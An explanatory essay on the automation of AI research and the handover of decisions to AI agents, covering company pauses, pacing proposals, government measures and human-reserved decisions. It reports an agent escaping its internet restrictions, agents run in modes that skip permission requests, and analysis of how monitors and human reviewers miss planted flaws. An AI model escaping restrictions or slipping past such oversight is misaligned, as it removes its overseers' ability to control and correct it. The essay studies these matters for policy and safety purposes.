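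OpenAI hasn't made clear how much decision-making it plans to hand over to AI. In September it announced that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", which can, under human direction, do well-defined work that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated researcher. OpenAI says it doesn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement (RSI) safely, and it added in November that its progress reports "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI". These positions are consistent only if OpenAI intends to stop somewhere between an automated researcher and a system that builds its own successor, and it hasn't said where.

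### The pressure to continue

Amdahl's law explains why it would be hard to stop there. If AI does a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster than people, and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole project runs

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times as fast. If AI does 90% of the work 50 times faster, the project runs about 8.5 times as fast. If it does 99% of the work, the project runs about 34 times as fast. Improving the AI achieves much less, because even an AI that was 500 times faster than people would only raise the speed from 8.5 to 9.8 if people still did a tenth of the work. The company would gain far more by giving up most of that tenth. Anthropic has already found that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input.

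The formula probably exaggerates the gain, because AI development also needs chips and experiments, which faster workers don't supply. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that research labour would have to become about five times faster to double the overall pace of AI progress, and reads an Anthropic estimate as implying about 40 times. If progress rises as a fixed power of the speed of labour, going from 90% to 99% automation would make progress about 80% faster under the first figure and about 30% faster under the second. Either gain could decide a close race, but a cautious company might be able to give up a 30% advantage.

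Control can also pass to AI without anyone choosing to hand it over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control permanently this way, even if no AI tried to take it. According to the paper, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose a reason to respond to what people want. Each replacement may make sense to whoever makes it, and the effects reinforce one another. For example, firms that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence governments that no longer need taxpayers.

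*Atria Dawn* contains a small example. Many researchers on the project ran their agents in modes that skip permission requests so that long jobs wouldn't stall. The paper says that convenience "rather than any deliberate allocation of authority" determined what the agents were allowed to do.

Critics reply that the theory underestimates what aligned AI could do for people. If everyone had a loyal and very capable AI adviser, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them vote, bargain or organise to keep it. Pensioners have kept their votes and incomes despite doing little paid work. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and a warning is useless to a company that can't act on it without losing to a rival. Loyal advisers might still help the rivals reach an agreement.

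The theory is also hard to test because almost any delegation seems to fit it. People handed arithmetic to calculators without losing control of anything important. A better sign of danger is whether people could take the work back. The *Atria Dawn* participants judged that 33.2% of the completed tasks they had done with AI would have been infeasible without it. People chose the goals in 95.4% of those tasks and could have told the agents to stop, but that would have meant abandoning the tasks they judged infeasible without AI.

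### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 two leading AI companies held back while their rivals continued, which suggests that competition does not make the handover inevitable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, the company paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another agent escaped its restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, testing and running its most capable models with tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

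These pauses show that a company in a race can stop, which disproves the strongest claim of inevitability. They are weaker evidence that a company could stop for long, because both companies were responding to security failures and meant to resume once they had better safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, less than two months after announcing the broader pause.

The pauses did not reverse the handover either. The typical OpenAI researcher used about $1,500 worth of agent use a day in September and $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A company can therefore stop training its best model while handing more of its daily research to the models it already has.

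Even so, few of the people closest to the work describe the outcome as fixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects reaching it soon would probably end in disaster, still writes, "The labs could choose to stop."

### Slowing down together

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed three measures meant to make it easier for any one company to stop. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate how fast it advances, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first measure without waiting for others.

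Anthropic did not slow down in the meantime. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that Amodei published his essay during the METR study that found Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. A company can want everyone to slow down and refuse to do so alone without contradicting itself, though this looks hypocritical. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its numbers to change if companies coordinated.

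Whether such an agreement would last depends on what the companies want. If each would rather slow down with the others than race ahead alone, each needs only assurance that the others are slowing down too, which evaluators inside the companies could provide. If each would rather race while the others wait, the same assurance makes cheating more attractive, and an agreement needs penalties. The companies' public statements don't show which is true. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted them to rely on independent evaluators.

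A joint slowdown also needs a measure that everyone accepts. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, but it doesn't measure improvements from later stages of training. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of the improvement between them came from those later stages, so a limit based on perplexity could have allowed it.

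Some of the pressure to slow down comes from the companies' own staff. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter calling on governments to "pace" AI development, and 1,386 of them signed it. For now they have some power because the companies still need them. That power will shrink as AI does more of their work, so the handover gradually weakens one of the groups best placed to refuse it.

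Fist, Khan and colleagues examined the letter's claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate badly. If pacing becomes necessary, they would first define how much automation of AI research is too dangerous. A company that crossed that line would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They warn that this will be impossible unless governments prepare now.

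During one week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. Raising that share to 30% would leave about a quarter less computing power for other research and development. Anthropic calls the 6% a conservative estimate, and some safety research depends more on people than on computing power.

### What governments have done

After Amodei's essay, Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules. Later that month he and six technology companies signed an accord on superintelligence. It provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026).

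Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to AI companies, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give emergency authority to the homeland security secretary. Neither bill had become law by November. But California has passed a law on independent organisations that verify AI safety, and in November a state agency recommended requiring companies to report their automation levels.

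Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws mostly don't require companies to disclose how far the handover has gone, let alone limit it. A government that can't see who is making the decisions will struggle to know when to use an emergency power. Voluntary access also has limits. METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety, but that check was dropped partway through the assessment.

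This record gives little support to people who think the handover is unstoppable, including those who accept Sutton's four steps, because no government has yet seriously tried to stop it and failed. But the record isn't reassuring either, because companies are handing over more work each month while the proposals to restrain them are still mostly voluntary or unfinished.

### Decisions reserved for people

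Refusing the whole handover may be unnecessary if people can keep the decisions that matter most. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies publish a list of decisions they will never delegate to AI, however capable it becomes. Their examples include:

- starting an expensive training run or greatly enlarging an experiment;
- deploying a model, inside the company or outside it;
- weakening the oversight of AI agents;
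- delaying or pausing development because of a risk;
- shutting down or replacing a model.

Companies would also report any case where an AI made one of these decisions anyway. Anthropic told investors in November that it was considering human approval for "certain decisions", but it hasn't said which.

A list like this could fail even if everyone follows it, because the agents' smaller choices may already have determined a project's direction. The Apollo report therefore suggests tracking how much computing power agents can use without approval. A company could lower that limit to make agents ask for approval more often.

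People also have to make the reserved decisions themselves instead of signing whatever an agent recommends. Planting bad proposals would test whether they do. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to test their ordinary safety checks similarly, by hiding flaws such as a secret entry point in a program and measuring how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Other industries already use such tests. American airport security projects images of imaginary weapons onto its screeners' X-ray displays, and medical laboratories have to process samples whose results the examiners already know.

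Testing the whole system matters because the losses multiply. Suppose monitors flag 90% of planted flaws, the automated ranking passes half of those to a person, and the person recognises 80% of what arrives. The company then catches only

$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 36\%$$

of the flaws, although two of the three stages look good. Companies would also need to count the good proposals that managers reject, since a manager who refused everything would get a perfect score on the planted ones. And reviewers who suspect a test may be more careful than usual, so the results will probably be too favourable.

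Review speed also needs testing. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could review only 50 a week, reviewing them all would take almost two years. Reviewers would presumably work faster in an emergency, but Pistillo and colleagues think governments should treat a growing delay as a warning that they may have to intervene.

Reserving decisions for people could greatly limit how much AI speeds up development, even if the decisions are few. Suppose a company takes 250 working days to develop a new model, and people spend 20 of those days on reserved decisions. If AI does everything else 50 times faster, the other 230 days shrink to less than five, but the reserved decisions still take 20. The company then works about ten times as fast as before, rather than 50 times. As its AI improves, those 20 days will increasingly seem to be the only thing holding the company back, and it will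 find them very hard to keep if its rivals have given up theirs.
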